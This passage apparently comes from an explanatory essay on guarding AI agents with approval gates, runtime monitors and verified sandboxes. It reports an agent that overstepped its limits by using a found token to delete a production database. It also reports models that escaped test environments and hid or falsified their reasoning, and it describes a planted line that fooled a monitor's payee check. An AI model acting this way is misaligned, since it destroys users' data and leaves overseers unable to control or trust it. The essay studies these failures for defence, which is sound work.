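Crane writes that customers could not limit Railway's tokens. Abdelwahab replies that narrower tokens existed, but that Railway's design did not make the right choice obvious. The narrower tokens Abdelwahab describes are each limited to one workspace, project or environment, but not to certain kinds of operation. If Crane needed to manage the live system's domains, even the narrowest token might have been able to delete that system's database. Only a separate login method for outside apps offered finer permissions.

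The instructions also had a gap. The rule the agent later quoted forbids destructive commands in git, a program for tracking changes to code, so an agent could have followed it exactly and still deleted the volume.

In *Ensuring proper AI security controls*, Lambert (2026) claims that a different check would have stopped the deletion. The harness in Lambert's personal assistant holds every tool call until the user approves it, unless the developer has marked the tool as read-only, so a new tool needs approval by default. But Lambert's model can use only the tools on Lambert's own server, whereas Cursor's agent could run commands. The check would have worked for PocketOS only if it also covered those commands and someone read the request carefully. A coding agent may run hundreds of commands in a day, so users are likely to approve some without reading them or to exempt commands from the check.

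Brooker's design does not depend on anyone paying attention. The agent can send data only to the gateway, so it cannot use a token it finds to contact Railway directly. This is easier to arrange for an agent in the cloud than for one on a developer's laptop, because an agent on a laptop often has to reach many sites. Brooker also expects cloud services to restrict each client strictly, because their designers generally assume that clients may be malicious, but Railway's token is a counterexample.

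Abdelwahab recommends that agents use Railway's newer connection for AI tools, which has short-lived tokens and a fixed set of operations. He writes that an agent therefore cannot "go rogue". This is true only if the agent has no other way to reach the API, and an agent that finds an account-wide token does have one, although a customer can now undo the deletion.

### From the approved call to the executed one

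Even when every call reaches the gate, the gate and the tool may interpret it differently. Suppose the shop's assistant requests a refund of "1.000". Software with American settings reads this as one dollar, and software with German settings reads it as a thousand. If the gate reads one dollar and the payment system reads a thousand, a refund far above the cap goes through. A developer can prevent this by converting the text to a number once and giving that number to both programs. Lambert's harness similarly executes exactly the bytes that the user approved.

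A proof about the gate usually doesn't cover the code that passes calls to it and runs the tools. In *Agenra*, a machine-checked core decides whether to allow each call, but ordinary Python code passes the call to the core and then runs the tool. The proofs assume that Python runs exactly the call that the core checked, that calls run one at a time, and that each tool does only what its description lists. In one experiment, the gate allowed a call to a tool that acted on several items, and the tool carried out a deletion that its description did not list.

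### Five rules on recorded attacks

A monitor can apply its rules correctly and still be wrong because of its input. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Kekatos, Lekidis et al., 2026) studied this by running an existing monitor, MonPoly, on recordings of agents. Some recordings came from AgentDojo, with GPT-4o as the agent, and others came from STAC, a set of 483 attacks in which a series of individually harmless tool calls leads to a harmful one.

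The team wrote five general rules. Each requires an earlier approval for one kind of action:

- deleting or cancelling something
- switching off a protection
- paying money
- sending data out
- operating a device or changing a setting.

The first rule, for example, is

G(deletes(a) → once approved(a)),

where G means "at every step" and "once" means "at some earlier point".

The rules flagged 71.8% of the STAC attacks and 70.1% of the 1,931 successful AgentDojo attacks. They also flagged 36 of 123 ordinary AgentDojo runs (29.3%). On banking tasks, they flagged 97.4% of successful attacks and 79.2% of ordinary runs, so a gate with these rules would have interrupted most legitimate banking tasks. Kekatos and colleagues recommend the rules only for selecting runs that a person should review.

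The false alarms occur because AgentDojo's user sends one message at the start and never gets a chance to approve anything. The rule "pay only after approval" therefore amounts to "never pay", and a list of forbidden actions would have given the same results. In recordings from τ-bench, where simulated users hold a conversation with the agent, 52.5% of 1,980 runs contain explicit permission before the agent changes anything. The rules would probably cause fewer false alarms there, but those recordings contain no attacks, so they cannot show how many attacks the rules would catch.

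Kekatos and colleagues also ran the STAC recordings through three monitors besides MonPoly, one of which has a machine-checked proof of correctness. All four flagged the same 347 attacks, which is strong evidence that MonPoly applied the rules correctly. But all four received a log prepared by the same script, which classified each tool by looking for fragments of words in its name. At first the script counted "ack" in a tool's name as a sign of approval. The fragment was meant to find acknowledgements, but it also matched unrelated tools for the chat service Slack. Correcting this and a similar error raised detection on AgentDojo from 61.6% to 70.1%. A proof about the monitor could not have revealed either error, because both occurred before the monitor received its input.

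### Records that an attacker can write

A more specific rule in the bank flags a payment only if the payee has not appeared earlier in the run as a party to a transaction. It raised false alarms in 6 of 25 ordinary runs, compared with 11 for the general rule on payments, but detection fell from 79.2% to 70.0%.

This rule relies on the record of the run, and an attacker can write to part of that record because it includes the messages and documents the agent reads. The researchers added one line naming the attacker's account to each run the rule had flagged. The line needed to affect only the monitor's check, so it did not have to deceive the model. In 94% of 403 bank runs, the monitor treated the account as a known payee after the line was added and no longer flagged the payment. For a similar rule about email recipients, the figure was 99% of 203 runs.

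The team repaired the rule by trusting a payee only if it appears in the response to a lookup that the agent itself made. None of the planted lines then worked, and the repair did not change detection or false alarms. The original and repaired rules gave identical results on recordings without planted lines, so ordinary testing would not have shown that the original was unsafe. The repair does not protect against someone who can forge a lookup or control the tool that answers it.

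Unlike the shop's refund cap, many rules need facts from outside the gate, and the developer has to establish who can change each fact.

### Permitted steps with a forbidden result

The deletion at PocketOS combined two things that coding agents routinely do: reading a file and sending a request over the internet. A gate that checks each step separately has little basis for blocking either. The STAC attacks work similarly, and 136 of the 483 escaped the five rules because no rule covered the type of action they ended with, such as changing a calendar or a spam filter.

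Even a small change to a set of permissions can allow an unintended combination of actions. In an example from *Agenra*, an agent may delete two items, A and B, once each. The gate has one permission for B and then one for A, and each call uses up the first permission that fits. Someone widens the first permission to cover either item. If the agent now deletes A first, it uses up the widened permission. It can then delete A a second time, which should be forbidden, and can no longer delete B, so loosening the permission also blocks a legitimate task.

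One remedy is to state the forbidden result and prove that no sequence of permitted calls leads to it. The proof works by induction, like the one for the robot and the wall. It shows that the starting state is acceptable, for instance because no secret data has reached the model, and that no permitted call leads from an acceptable state to an unacceptable one. *Tether* (2026) has an LLM write such proofs in Lean. If the policy is faulty, the LLM can instead look for a counterexample, a series of permitted calls that ends in an unacceptable state.

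Such a proof would have helped PocketOS only if the model of the system had included the token in the file.

### What stronger models change

A proof about the wrapper still holds for a stronger model, but that model is more likely to find something the proof left out. Suppose a wrapper has ten flaws that nobody has noticed. A model with a 1% chance of finding each one, independently, finds at least one about 10% of the time. A model with a 30% chance for each finds at least one about 97% of the time. A wrapper that has worked for years with weaker models may therefore fail soon after a model upgrade.

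Models have become much better at finding such flaws. In September 2026, OpenAI said that its Astra model had reached a "critical" threshold for cybersecurity, and it limited the model's strongest cybersecurity abilities to trusted testers at first, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI's models had exploited security flaws, left their test environments and broken into another AI company's systems. Anthropic and Meta have reported similar escapes in internal tests, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026).

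In November, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) cited more than two dozen sources who said that the two companies' unreleased models had been difficult, if not impossible, to contain or control in internal tests. Together these reports are good evidence that leading laboratories have not achieved complete mediation in practice. They are weaker evidence against gates themselves, because a test environment can fail through a software bug, a stray password or a mistaken approval while every gate works correctly.

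Some checks will probably weaken more than others as models improve. Mills's sources say that the most advanced models sometimes hide their reasoning or write a misleading version of it, and one researcher expects models smarter than people to be able to trick people. This makes monitors that read a model's reasoning less reliable, along with human reviewers who approve requests based on the model's explanation. A gate that compares a refund with a number in its own database doesn't rely on anything the model says about its reasons, although a bug in the gate's code could still make it fail.

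### Proving the wrapper's own code

The same progress makes such bugs easier to rule out. Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026), in *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, verified xv6, a small Unix-like operating system used in teaching. Its kernel has 6,657 lines of code. Claude Code wrote most of the proof under their direction, and the Rocq proof checker confirmed it. The work took 102 days, including developing the method, and uncovered 11 bugs in the kernel.

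The proof is about 1.6 million lines long, or 240 for each line of the kernel. *Towards Real-World Industrial-Scale Verification* (2026) gives about 200,000 lines of proof for the 8,700 lines of C in the verified kernel seL4, or 23 per line. The greater length is acceptable because people have to read only the theorem, not the proof. Kaashoek and Zeldovich stress that they proved one precise statement, not that xv6 is free of bugs.

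The theorem also covers a sandbox for unverified programs. A program in the sandbox cannot corrupt the kernel, and it can change only files that another program has already opened for it. The program could be an agent, so this is the kind of guarantee a wrapper needs. But the theorem does not rule out data leaking from one program to another, which would matter for an agent that handles customer records. The theorem also relies on a mathematical model of the processor. The team found and fixed a bug in that model, so mistakes in the trusted base are a practical concern.

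Researchers have also begun to verify the gates themselves. *LEANGUARD* (2026) proves that its gate's decision procedure matches the formal meaning of its rules. On τ²-bench, agents made at least 33 forbidden calls without the gate and none with it, and task success did not change significantly. When the gate blocks a call, it can search for a similar one and return it with a proof that the rules permit it, but the proof does not show that the user would want the new call.

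The cost of verification was still an obstacle at the end of 2025. *VeruSAGE-Bench* (2025) put it at tens or even hundreds of dollars for a single function, which must be verified again after every edit. The tools have since become simpler to use. *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* (2026) found that general coding agents wrote better proofs than systems built for the purpose. A gate is usually small and changes less often than the agent behind it, so it is one of the cheaper programs to verify.

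Easier proofs would not by themselves have saved PocketOS's database, because even a perfectly verified gate on the agent's tools cannot block the use of a token that works without the gate. A verified sandbox could have helped more. The one in xv6 stops a program from opening files by name, so an agent inside it could not have opened the file with the token. But a coding agent has to open files to do its work, so someone would still have to decide which files it may read and make sure that none of them contains a password.
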